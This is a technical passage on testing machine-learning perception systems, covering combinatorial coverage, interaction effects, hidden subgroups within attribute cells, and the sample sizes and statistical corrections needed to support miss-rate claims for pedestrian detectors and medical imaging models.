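Earlier work had found that the usefulness of coverage varies greatly between datasets. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, tried to fix this with metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They used six tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and rice, and no images.

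One study trained three simple classifiers on ten random splits of each table and separated the correctly classified test rows from the errors. It then counted how many of the attribute combinations in the training data were missing from each group. A larger difference between the groups was taken to mean that errors could be anticipated better. The study tested six tables with three values of t, the number of attributes in a combination. In 10 of these 18 cases, at least one of three metric-learning methods produced a larger difference than the original data, and in five the best result was equal. In the remaining three cases, all on the rice data, all three methods did worse.

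Picking the best of three methods in each case favours metric learning, and the methods learned their transformations from all the data, including the test rows. A more basic problem is that there are far more correctly classified rows than misclassified ones. The wine test sets have about 36 rows, and a classifier that is 85% accurate gets about five of them wrong. Each row has 13 features, and therefore 78 pairs, so five rows can contain at most 390 pairs. The 31 correct rows can contain many more, so they would lack fewer of the training pairs even if the errors were random.

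Cody and Freeman found that the difference between the groups grew with the classifier's accuracy. They interpret this as a better ability to anticipate errors, but a more accurate classifier also makes fewer errors, which would itself increase the difference. Comparing the errors with random groups of the same size would show whether this explains the whole increase. They concede that the results still depend heavily on the dataset.

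### The objection that most combinations are unnatural

In 2019, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao criticized coverage measures for neural networks, mainly those that count combinations of active units inside the network. According to Cody and colleagues, they argued that dividing the values into ranges creates a huge space of combinations. Natural inputs fill only a tiny part of it, and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network, fill most of the rest. High coverage would then come mostly from unnatural inputs. In initial experiments, Li and colleagues also found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs.

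Cody and colleagues reply that SDCC compares two sets of natural data and never counts combinations that appear in neither. This reply works for comparing datasets, but not for covering arrays, which have to include every combination the constraints allow. The better defence of arrays is that named attributes produce far fewer absurd combinations than internal units do. Rain at night is ordinary, and testers can exclude snow in a heatwave with a constraint. The objection is stronger against stacked image changes, since seven of them together may produce an image that no camera would produce.

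They also say that their results on digits falsify the claim that coverage and errors are uncorrelated. They argue that measuring the data directly is equivalent to measuring the network's input layer. But the attributes they measured were not the pixels in that layer, and the correlation disappeared without the autoencoder regions. Their experiment shows that one kind of coverage can correlate with errors on one dataset, which is compatible with the critics' finding about internal units.

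### How many conditions does a network failure need?

Most recorded failures of ordinary software required only a few conditions, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues hypothesized that the same is true of neural networks. Each of their tests could combine up to seven changes, so their results can't show how many of those changes a failure required.

The pattern may not hold for neural networks, because each difficult condition may only make a network slightly more likely to fail. A network might detect a pedestrian who is somewhat dark, distant and blurred, but miss the same pedestrian when a fourth problem is added.

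*TestifAI* has the closest evidence on average accuracy. Its team tested five models, four of them image models, on every combination of three changes, such as blur and brightness, each at six levels including zero. Of the 216 combinations, one has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. The team trained a simple statistical model on the results for combinations with at most two changes and used it to predict the results for those with three.

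More than 90% of the predictions were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy, although 91 of the 216 were for tests the statistical model had trained on. For the 27 combinations with all three changes at level 3 or above, none of which were in the training data, the predicted average was off by at most 11 points. Training on tests with one or two changes gave better predictions than training on the same number of random tests. Tests of pairs therefore provide much of the information needed to predict average accuracy. The team warns that the method can go wrong when three or more changes interact in ways that don't show up in pairs, and suggests running some three-way tests as a check.

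An average over thousands of images can be predictable even if the individual failures are not. Wan and Wang's figures allow a rough count of individual failures, like the one for software. Qwen2.5-VL answered 1,072 of the original questions correctly. It failed 532 of these under at least one single change, and another 155 only under a combination. A single change was enough for 77% of the questions it failed under any test. For the other three models, the share is 74% to 84%.

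This resembles the software data, but the tests never made more than one change to the image and one to the text, so they could not reveal a failure that requires three changes. The number of conditions would also double if testers counted kind and strength as separate attributes, as in the pairwise arrays.

### A fully crossed experiment

To answer this question for a pedestrian detector, testers could vary five attributes (light, weather, occlusion, distance and lens condition), each with an easy and a difficult value. They would render 1,000 simulated scenes in all 2^5 = 32 combinations of these values, keeping the pedestrian and street the same within each scene. The resulting 32,000 images would form a fully crossed test set.

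Let m(T) be the miss rate when the attributes in set T have their difficult values and all others have their easy ones. The interaction effect of a set S is

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × m(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of attributes in S. For fog and night, this is

d = m(fog and night) − m(fog) − m(night) + m(neither)

The result is the part of the miss rate that appears only when all the conditions in S occur together. Here is an invented example with three of the attributes.

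| Difficult conditions | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fog | 6% |
| Night | 5% |
| Occlusion | 10% |
| Fog and night | 11% |
| Fog and occlusion | 16% |
| Night and occlusion | 15% |
| All three | 45% |

Individually, the three conditions raise the miss rate from 2% by 4, 3 and 8 percentage points. Each pair adds 2 points beyond the individual effects. Without a three-way interaction, the miss rate in the last row would be 2 + 15 + 6 = 23%. It is 45%, so the three-way interaction adds 22 points, and a team that extrapolated from pairs would expect about half the true miss rate.

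A standard analysis of variance would make such effects look smaller, because it measures each effect as an average over all the cells. If a detector always failed when all three conditions were present and never otherwise, the three-way interaction would account for only one-seventh of the variation.

Testers should also check whether an interaction remains when they multiply success rates instead of adding miss rates, since success rates multiply when the causes of failure are independent. *TestifAI* suggests multiplying the accuracies under each single change, but this works only for a model that makes no errors on unaltered images. Its object detector was right 82.2% of the time on those images. If two changes had no effect, accuracy under each would still be 82.2%, and multiplying would wrongly predict 68% for both together. Dividing the product by the accuracy on unaltered images corrects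 this.

Testers would also use the same images to find the smallest set of difficult values that causes a miss in each scene the detector handles correctly under easy conditions but misses in some other cell. If nearly all these sets contained one or two values, the software pattern would hold for this detector and these attributes. If many contained four or five, pairwise and three-way arrays could easily omit them.

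Another condition in the same test can mask a failure, so testers should also select scenes from the full results using pairwise arrays, three-way arrays and equally large random samples, and count the failing scenes in each selection.

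## Does a model behave uniformly within an attribute cell?

The uniformity assumption lets a test on one image stand for the rest of its cell. It has a strict version and a statistical version, which justify different conclusions.

### All alike, or equally likely to fail

In the strict sense, a model behaves uniformly within a cell if it passes on every input or fails on every input. Equivalence classes in ordinary software testing assume this kind of uniformity. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) states the assumption as a hypothesis that a program that passes one test in a group passes them all.

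Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, adapt this to automated driving. Experts believe a cell is uniform, and they keep that belief as long as all the tests run so far in the cell have the same result. For example, they might expect a model to detect any vehicle ahead on a straight road in sunny weather. If the model misses a white vehicle on a sunny road covered in snow, they have to give up that belief.

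In the statistical version of uniformity, every input in a cell has the same chance of failure. Wiesbrock's criterion is to stop refining a partition once this holds, but he concedes that, with realistic capacities, "it is hardly possible to define such a refinement systematically".

The statistical version of the assumption makes sense only for groups of images. A trained detector normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so the failure rate of a single image is either 0 or 1. If the assumption holds, each part of a cell should have the same failure rate no matter how testers subdivide the cell, as long as they do so without looking at the results.

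Suppose a cell consists of subgroups, where subgroup g makes up a share w_g of the cell and has the failure rate p_g. The average failure rate of the cell is

p = Σ w_g × p_g

The strict version requires every p_g to be 0 or every p_g to be 1, while the statistical version requires only that every p_g equal p. SMIRK's images with a pedestrian at the edge of the frame violate the strict version because the detector found most of these pedestrians but not all. They could still satisfy the statistical version if nothing else about the images affected the chance of a miss.

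### What testers can conclude

| Assumption about the cell | Images the tester needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All pass or all fail | one | the result for every image |
| Equal failure rates | enough from any part of the cell | the failure rate in every part and for any mix |
| None | a random sample of the cell | the average failure rate for the mix sampled |

A random sample from a cell puts a bound on the average failure rate without assuming that the model behaves uniformly within the cell. If the model fails on 5% of the cell's images, a randomly drawn image has a 5% chance of failing, whether the failures are spread evenly or all come from one subgroup.

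But an average can hide a higher miss rate in a subgroup. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million. The system then appears to meet the requirement, even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often.

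The average also changes with the mix of cases in the cell. Suppose 90% of the cyclists in a night-time cell have lights, and a detector misses 1% of cyclists with lights and 40% of those without. The average miss rate is 0.9 + 4 = 4.9%. In a city where 30% of cyclists ride without lights, the same detector and cell definition would give 0.7 + 12 = 12.7%.

### After 299 passed tests

Suppose a detector always misses 0.5% of the pedestrians in a cell, perhaps those who hold an open umbrella in front of them, and finds everyone else. One random image passes with a probability of 99.5%, and a tester who relied on the strict version would then conclude that the whole cell passes. Even 299 random images all pass with a probability of

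0.995^299 = 22%

If a detector passes 299 tests in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its average failure rate is below 1%. In this example the conclusion is true, even though the detector never finds a person behind an umbrella. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that random evaluation rarely detects the harms that small subgroups may suffer.

Suppose a second detector also misses 0.5% of pedestrians, but because of details that change from frame to frame, so every pedestrian is equally likely to be missed. The two detectors would perform identically in tests on single random images. On the road, over ten frames with independent errors, the second detector would almost never miss the same person every time, while the first would miss an umbrella carrier in all ten. Testers can tell the two apart only by looking at what the missed pedestrians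 have in common or by testing several images of the same person.

### Subgroups in medical images

Some of the clearest evidence of variation within a named class comes from medicine, where researchers call it hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network for detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

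The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors were already treating. A hospital that wanted to find untreated cases, which can be fatal, should have expected an AUC closer to 0.77.

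The same paper reports a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. These networks are old, but newer work still finds large differences. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports results for subgroups that a search found. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model identifies.

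| Subgroup | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Males with high body mass index | 89% | 10% ± 10 |
| Support devices, unknown | 91% | 15% ± 4 |
| Support devices, unknown (another group) | 89% | 39% ± 18 |
| Males, unknown | 91% | 37% ± 9 |

Accuracy is almost the same in all four groups, because most people in them don't have the condition and the model is usually right to answer "no". Sensitivity varies much more, although the margins of error are wide. The two groups with support devices have the same description but seem to differ in sensitivity, which suggests that an unrecorded factor affects the result. One group in the study has a sensitivity of 98%, but it consists of cases where the model answered "yes", so a high figure is almost guaranteed.

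"Pneumothorax" is a single value of one attribute, while a cell in a perception test may fix ten attributes at once. A model's behavior should usually vary less within a narrower cell. The medical results therefore show that hidden subgroups can matter, but they don't measure how much behavior varies within a typical driving cell.

### One change at a time in rendered scenes

In a rendered scene, researchers can keep the listed attributes fixed and change something else. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, tested a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on a virtual coffee mug. The classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, so the team filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7% of viewpoints. A tester who listed the object and viewpoint but not the liquid would put all the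 images from one viewpoint in the same cell.

Some of the other 79.3% of viewpoints may have contained only failures, because an answer could change from "bucket" to "pill bottle" and be wrong both times. Even in easy poses on a white background, the classifier recognized this mug only 13.4% of the time.

The team's test with an orange is better evidence. The classifier was usually right when the orange appeared at twice its normal size, but it failed at that size against one brightly lit mountain landscape. The cell "orange, large" therefore included a background on which the model did badly. The team then recreated scenes with real objects to check that such failures were not due to the rendering. The classifier had been right on half of these scenes in simulation, and its results on the photographs matched those on the rendered images in 85% of cases.

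*PUG* (2023), a set of rendered image collections from Meta, includes one that varies a single factor at a time for objects from 151 classes. These are the accuracies of two classifiers:

| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Size varied | Texture varied | Background varied | Light varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 84.3% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |

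The two classifiers do almost equally well on ordinary photographs, but ViT-Base does much worse than the other whichever factor varies. The rendered images themselves probably cause part of the drop for both. The table suggests that light is worth adding to a list of attributes, but it doesn't show the spread within a fixed cell because each figure is an average over a factor's values.

Another of these collections, PUG: Animals, could show that spread. It contains 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. If a tester defines cells without the background, the other attributes give 70 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 3,360 cells of 64 images each, and the tester could count the cells in which the model gets some images right and others wrong. The paper instead compares accuracy on familiar and new backgrounds. A network trained on 50 of the backgrounds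 was right on more than 99% of its training images, but on only about 80% of images with the 14 backgrounds it had never seen.

### Adding an attribute to a cell

To test a cell for uniformity, testers can label its images with an unlisted attribute and compare failure rates across that attribute's values. They could find candidate attributes by reviewing failures, as the radiologist did, or by asking a language model. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* includes a prompt for generating 15 to 25 risky groups of images for a pedestrian detector in German cities, each with a simple way to tag the images and a typical failure, and ten risky combinations.

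Suppose testers have 300 random images from one cell and add an attribute for umbrellas.

| | Misses | Images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 9 | 100 | 9% |
| No umbrella | 6 | 200 | 3% |
| Total | 15 | 300 | 5% |

If umbrellas made no difference, the testers would expect about five misses in the first group and ten in the second. By a chi-squared test, a difference at least as large as the one they observed would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time, so they have reason to suspect that umbrellas affect the miss rate. However, if they tried 20 irrelevant attributes, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. They should confirm the difference on new images before splitting the cell.

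A new attribute may also matter only in combination with an existing one. *CIFA* (2026), an audit method for face analysis, groups people by demographic attributes, then by visual conditions, then by both together. Comparing the three sets of results shows whether a failure comes from one kind of attribute or from the combination.

Testers should first account for any attribute with a very strong effect. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed very small pedestrians from their search for weak groups partly because size would have dominated the results and hidden other weaknesses. Comparing pedestrians with and without umbrellas only at similar sizes would serve the same purpose.

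### Differences between recording sites

A failure may have a cause that nobody has thought of. In medicine, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that relevant failures don't always match the metadata developers have. Testers can still look for signs of an unknown cause by comparing the places where they recorded the images.

Suppose they have images of the same cell from several sites, with n_j images and x_j misses at site j, and an overall miss rate of p. They calculate

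X² = Σ (x_j − n_j × p)² / (n_j × p × (1 − p))

If all the sites have the same miss rate, X² should be close to the number of sites minus one. For example, ten sites with 100 images each might have 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 15 misses. The overall miss rate is then 5%, and X² is 160 / 4.75 = 33.7, although chance alone would give about 9. If the sites had the same miss rate, a value this high would occur less than once in 1,000 times, so something in the cell differs between sites.

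This calculation treats the images as independent. If the site with 15 misses contributed 15 consecutive frames of one pedestrian, the testers have found one difficult pedestrian rather than a difficult site. Using one frame per pedestrian avoids this problem. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* similarly notes that in medical studies, many measurements of one person don't replace measurements of different people. It also warns that apparent differences can come from the data collection, such as from device drift. At a recording site, the cause might be an annotator who draws looser boxes.

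A site may also have more of some difficult subgroup. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), a variable explains a difference in performance between groups if the difference disappears when all the groups are given the same distribution of that variable. In the cyclist example, the two cities have miss rates of 4.9% and 12.7%, but weighting both results to the same share of cyclists without lights would make them equal. If a gap remained after weighting, the testers would have to look for another cause.

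Equal results at all sites do not prove that the cell is uniform. If 0.5% of pedestrians at every site hold umbrellas in front of themselves, the results will look alike across sites even if the detector misses all of those pedestrians.

### Groups that have no name

An algorithm can also form the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Only 17% of the images in the first cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the second, so the clusters pointed to the subgroup that the radiologist had noticed. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed. Metal hardware, which made abnormal images easier to recognize, appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

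*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason clustering can fail. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine took an image, so the internal features may contain little trace of a difference that still affects the answer.

Any method of this kind needs to be checked on images that it did not use to form the groups. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses groups that reflect shortcuts, which are misleading cues that a model has learned to rely on. It ranks held-out images by a risk score based on these groups. For every dataset and type of network compared, the riskiest 20% of images contained substantially more than the roughly 20% of errors expected if all images were equally likely to fail. Testers could do the same within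 a single cell to test the statistical version directly, without naming the cause.

### Splitting cells until the images run out

When a new test contradicts earlier ones in its cell, Cheng and Yan suggest changing the model if it is at fault. For a neural network, this usually means retraining, which can change the results in every other cell, so testers have to repeat their earlier tests. If the model is working as intended, they can refine the partition by splitting an existing value or adding an attribute. For example, if the model misses a white lorry in heavy snow, they might add an attribute for snow and separate white vehicles from the rest.

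The paper's formal definition only requires the new attribute to take one value for the new image and another for all the earlier ones. Such an attribute always removes the contradiction, even if it only means "is image 4,812". An attribute is useful only if testers can recognize it in other images before they know the results.

A new attribute also invalidates a claim of full t-way coverage, though restoring coverage takes few tests. Suppose the Bosch team added a two-valued attribute to its ten-attribute intersection model, and only the newest image had the second value. Each of the five possible street conditions must now appear with that value, and one already does, so four more tests would be enough to restore pairwise coverage.

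Cheng and Yan tried automatic refinement on a network that steers a car using six numbers, such as its sideways speed, instead of images. Each number started with a single range. Whenever two tests in the same cell led to different classes of steering, such as "straight" and "left turn", the program tried to cut a range in two. The number of complete cells grows much faster than the number of ranges, because it is the product of the number of ranges for each input.

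| Tests so far | Ranges for the six inputs | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| 40,000 | 39, 21, 18, 13, 12, 3 | 6.9 million |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11.7 million |

According to the paper, the number of cuts grows slowly after 40,000 tests because most new tests agree with earlier ones. But even all 80,000 tests could occupy at most 0.7% of the cells. A cell with only one test can't contain a contradiction, so much of the apparent agreement may reflect how few tests share a cell.

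Checking for equal failure rates needs even more data. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, calculate that testing a claimed failure rate of 5%, ±0.5 percentage points, takes 9,326 tests per cell, even with fairly lenient limits on the risk of a wrong conclusion. For the 9,216 valid cells of the Bosch model, that would be about 86 million images. They acknowledge that this is too many for a whole ODD, and suggest generating images and using more efficient estimates.

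Comparing two halves of a cell is easier, but testers still run out of images quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model fails on 5% of the images in one half and 10% in the other, they need roughly 430 images in each half. A cell with 1,000 images is large enough for one such comparison, but splitting each half again leaves about 250 images per part, which is too few to detect the same difference as reliably.

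When testers stop finding differences within cells, the cells may be uniform, or there may be too few images to detect the differences that remain. If two halves of a cell each have five misses in 100 images, the observed difference in miss rate is zero, but the true difference could be up to about six percentage points in either direction, so reporting that range is more honest than calling the cell uniform.

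### Finding weaknesses with imperfect cells

Wiesbrock defends imperfect partitions by arguing that, statistically, any approximation of the underlying population is better than none. He advises testers to make the partition as fine as they can.

Testers who mainly want to find weaknesses have a simpler defence, because they only need failure rates to differ between cells, not to be equal within them. In the Cityscapes images, the worst pedestrian group that Gannamaneni and colleagues found had an estimated error rate seven times the overall rate. The model still found most of the people in that group, so its behaviour was not uniform within the group, but the developers learned where to look for failures. SMIRK's edge-of-frame slice was useful for the same reason.

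A cell's miss rate can reveal a weak subgroup if the subgroup makes up a large enough part of the cell. For example, if a detector misses everyone in a subgroup and 1% of everyone else, a cell where the subgroup makes up 20% of the people has a miss rate of 20.8%, which stands out. If the subgroup makes up only 0.5%, the miss rate is 1.5%, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

Sampling by a listed attribute can also expose an unlisted one that tends to occur with it. Suppose that 0.5% of all pedestrians hold an umbrella in front of them, but 8% of those in the rain do. A random sample of 30 pedestrians would have a 14% chance of including at least one umbrella holder, while a sample of 30 from the rain cells would have a 92% chance, even if no tester had thought of umbrellas. A smear on the lens has no such connection to weather, pose or distance, so partitioning by those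 three would not make a sample more likely to include it.

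## How many test images does each cell need?

A dozen or so test images will usually reveal a serious weakness in a cell, but it takes hundreds or thousands to show that misses are rare. The simplest calculations treat the images as independent random draws from the cell. They put an upper bound only on the average miss rate across the cell, so the rate in a small subgroup may be much higher.

### No misses in 299 images

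Suppose a detector misses a share p of the pedestrians in a cell. It finds all the pedestrians in a random sample of n with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim that the miss rate is below p, the team needs a sample so large that a detector with a miss rate of p or more would rarely get through it without a miss. If "rarely" means with a probability of at most α, then

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

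With p = 1% and α = 5%, the result is 298.1, so the team needs 299 images. For a limit of 0.1% it needs 2,995. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the limit, which gives 300 and 3,000.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a detector that misses 1% or more of the pedestrians would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A detector that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

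The same equation gives 1 − α^(1/n) as the limit that a sample of n images can support. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect.

| Images, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

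A single correct detection, which is all that many combinations get in a covering array, rules out only miss rates above 95%.

### Allowing for some misses

The zero-failure rule rejects many good detectors, and even one with half the permitted miss rate would usually fail. The team can allow up to c misses if it uses more images. It then needs the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) ≤ α, summed over j = 0 to c

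For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, this gives the following numbers.

| Misses allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. Suppose it starts with 299 images, sees one miss, and then adds 174 images in the hope of ending with one miss in 473. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

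Power analysis also takes into account how often a good detector should pass. Wiesbrock gives an approximate formula, which in slightly different notation is

n ≥ (z_a × √(p_1(1 − p_1)) + z_b × √(p_0(1 − p_0)))² / (p_0 − p_1)²

Here p_0 is the limit on the miss rate and p_1 is the miss rate the team expects. If a detector with the expected miss rate should pass 80% of the time, z_a is 0.84. For a 5% risk of accepting a detector whose miss rate is at the limit, z_b is 1.645. With a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, the team needs about 1,990 images.

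The number of images needed rises steeply as the detector's true rate approaches the limit. With a limit of 0.1%, the formula gives about 20,000 images for a true rate of 0.05%, but about 600,000 for 0.09%. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) examines the same limit with exact binomial intervals and calls the sample sizes in its examples practically manageable. That may be true for one claim about a whole perception system, but collecting 20,000 images for each of several thousand cells is much less practical.

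After a test, the team can report a Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. For 5 misses in 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The lower end is the miss rate at which five or more misses would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would. The usual approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.7% to 9.3%, which is too low at both ends.

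Small samples can also reverse a ranking. *The missing link* (2021) tested a perception model on road images from the KITTI dataset and calculated upper bounds on its error rate at 99% confidence. The measured error rate was lower in the 67 crowded frames than in the 1,479 ordinary ones (4.5% against 5.2%), but the upper bound was higher (11.0% against 6.7%). The margins match the usual normal approximation, which is unreliable for the crowded frames because only three of them had errors. An exact one-sided calculation gives an upper bound of about 14% for those frames.

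### From one cell to 9,216

The Bosch model of a child at an intersection has 9,216 valid cells and 321 valid pairs of values. To support a miss rate below 1% in every cell, the team would need

299 × 9,216 = 2,755,584 images

Pairs require far fewer images. Covering each pair once takes at least 20 images, so covering each pair 299 times takes at least 20 × 299 = 5,980.

*Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) studies arrays in which every combination appears at least λ times. It notes that repeating an ordinary covering array λ times always produces such an array. Repeating the 21 pairwise tests 299 times, with new images each time, would take 6,279 images, so the smallest possible number for the Bosch model is between 5,980 and 6,279.

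Repeating the same 21 tests is a poor way to collect 299 images of each pair, though. If icy streets at night appear in only one of those tests, all 299 images of that pair would share the same values for the other eight attributes. They would support a claim about that one cell, not about icy nights in general. The other attributes have to vary, and the team must choose the proportions.

A claim about a pair is much weaker than a claim about each of its cells. The pair "icy and night" contains 288 valid cells, so 299 images provide about one per cell. If the cells are weighted equally, a detector that failed on every image in two cells and on none in the rest would have a miss rate of only 0.7% for the pair.

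Requiring no misses in any pair can also reject a detector that is well within the limit. A detector that misses 0.1% of pedestrians everywhere, a tenth of the limit, has only a 0.25% chance of finding all 5,980. It would need a miss rate of about 1 in 27,000 to pass 80% of the time. A realistic plan has to allow for some misses, which means more images per pair.

### Claims about many pairs at once

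With 321 separate tests, chance alone will produce some wrong claims. If every pair had a miss rate of exactly 1%, about 16 of them would pass a 299-image test, and the team would report those pairs as better than they are.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of claims. For pairs, α becomes 0.05 / 321 = 0.000156, and the zero-failure rule then requires 873 images per pair. With the same correction for cells, the rule requires 1,207 images per cell.

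| Claim | Images for each | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, no correction | 299 | 5,980 |
| Pairs, Bonferroni | 873 | 17,460 |
| Cells, no correction | 299 | 2.76 million |
| Cells, Bonferroni | 1,207 | 11.1 million |

With this correction, the number of images needed per claim grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. Making 9,216 claims instead of one requires about four times as many images for each.

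A team that makes a single all-or-nothing claim does not need the correction. Suppose the team will claim that every pair has a miss rate below 1% only if all 321 pairs pass. If the claim is false, at least one pair has a miss rate of 1% or more, and that pair would fail its test and block the claim at least 95% of the time. The correction matters when the team publishes a list of only the pairs that passed.

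When searching for weak pairs, a few false alarms are acceptable if most alarms are real, so a different kind of control is needed. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, following a procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg. For each pair, the tester calculates the probability of a result at least this bad if the pair were acceptable. The tester then ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most k × 0.05 / 321, and flags the first k pairs. The threshold for the twentieth pair is therefore 0.0031 rather than 0.000156.

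*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined this procedure with several statistical tests on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations in 26 groups, or about 38 per group. One of its new tests detected more of the real differences than the standard t-test, especially when the data were skewed. Rare misses are also heavily skewed, so exact binomial tests suit them better than a t-test. The simulated groups did not overlap, but each street image belongs to 45 pairs, so one very difficult image could help to flag several of them.

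The team may also want an interval for every group, with 95% confidence that all the intervals contain their true values. Making each group's margin proportional to its standard error keeps the intervals for large groups narrower than giving every group the same margin. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) explains that a common margin becomes impractically wide because it has to cover the smallest groups, which have the largest errors. For example, with a true miss rate of 5%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for 30 images but 0.4 for 3,000.

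*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues for measures based on hypothesis tests partly because they encourage developers to collect more data. In the KITTI example, a team that must report its upper bound of 11.0% has a reason to find more crowded frames, which it might prefer not to do if it reported only the measured 4.5%.

### Limits far below one percent

Safety requirements can be much stricter than 1%. Wiesbrock argues that the system in his railway example must miss no more than one person in 100 million for each skin colour separately. Showing this would take about 300 million independent images per group, with no misses.

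In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) make a similar calculation for road deaths. They assume that drivers in Germany cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, that automated cars should be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors may account for only part of the remaining risk. In the best case, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At a minimum wage, labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of the inputs are rough guesses, but most teams could not afford even a thousandth of that cost.

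Using two detectors would help if their errors were independent. Suppose a pedestrian is missed only when both fail. If each has a miss rate below 10%, both together would miss fewer than 1%. Showing that takes just 36 images per detector with no misses, at 97.5% confidence for each. But Gottschalk and his colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on letters, digits and small photographs, and found a correlation of close to 0.60 between the errors of even the most diverse ones. With that correlation, two detectors that each miss 10% would both miss

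0.10 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 6.4%

of the pedestrians. A team that assumed independence would be wrong by a factor of more than six.

### Thirty frames from one drive

Frames from the same drive often show the same pedestrian, street and light, so the counts above overstate what a video can prove. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. For n frames from drives of m frames each, the number of independent images that would be equally informative is

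n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if results from the same drive are no more alike than results from different drives, and 1 if the detector either finds every pedestrian in a drive or misses them all. With ten drives of 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 frames provide as much information as about 19 independent images. If the detector misses no pedestrians, 19 images support a miss rate below roughly 15%. A tester who treated all 300 frames as independent would claim a miss rate below 1%.

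Longer recordings hardly help, because a drive of any length counts as at most 1/ρ independent images, which is two in this example. To match 299 independent images, the team would need 155 drives of 30 frames, or 299 drives with one frame from each. The second option takes more driving but only about a fifteenth of the labelling.

The 0.5 is only an example. If ρ were 0.1, the same 300 frames would be worth about 77 images. Testers can estimate ρ from earlier results, but not from a test without misses, because then all frames have the same result. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only approximate for zero-failure tests. When the correlation is unknown, the safest choice is to use one frame per drive.

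Gottschalk and colleagues suggest thinning the frames by distance instead, keeping one for every 1 to 10 metres driven. They call this an ad hoc assumption. It looks optimistic for a pedestrian detector, because a car at 50 km/h covers ten metres in less than a second, and the same person will probably still be in view.

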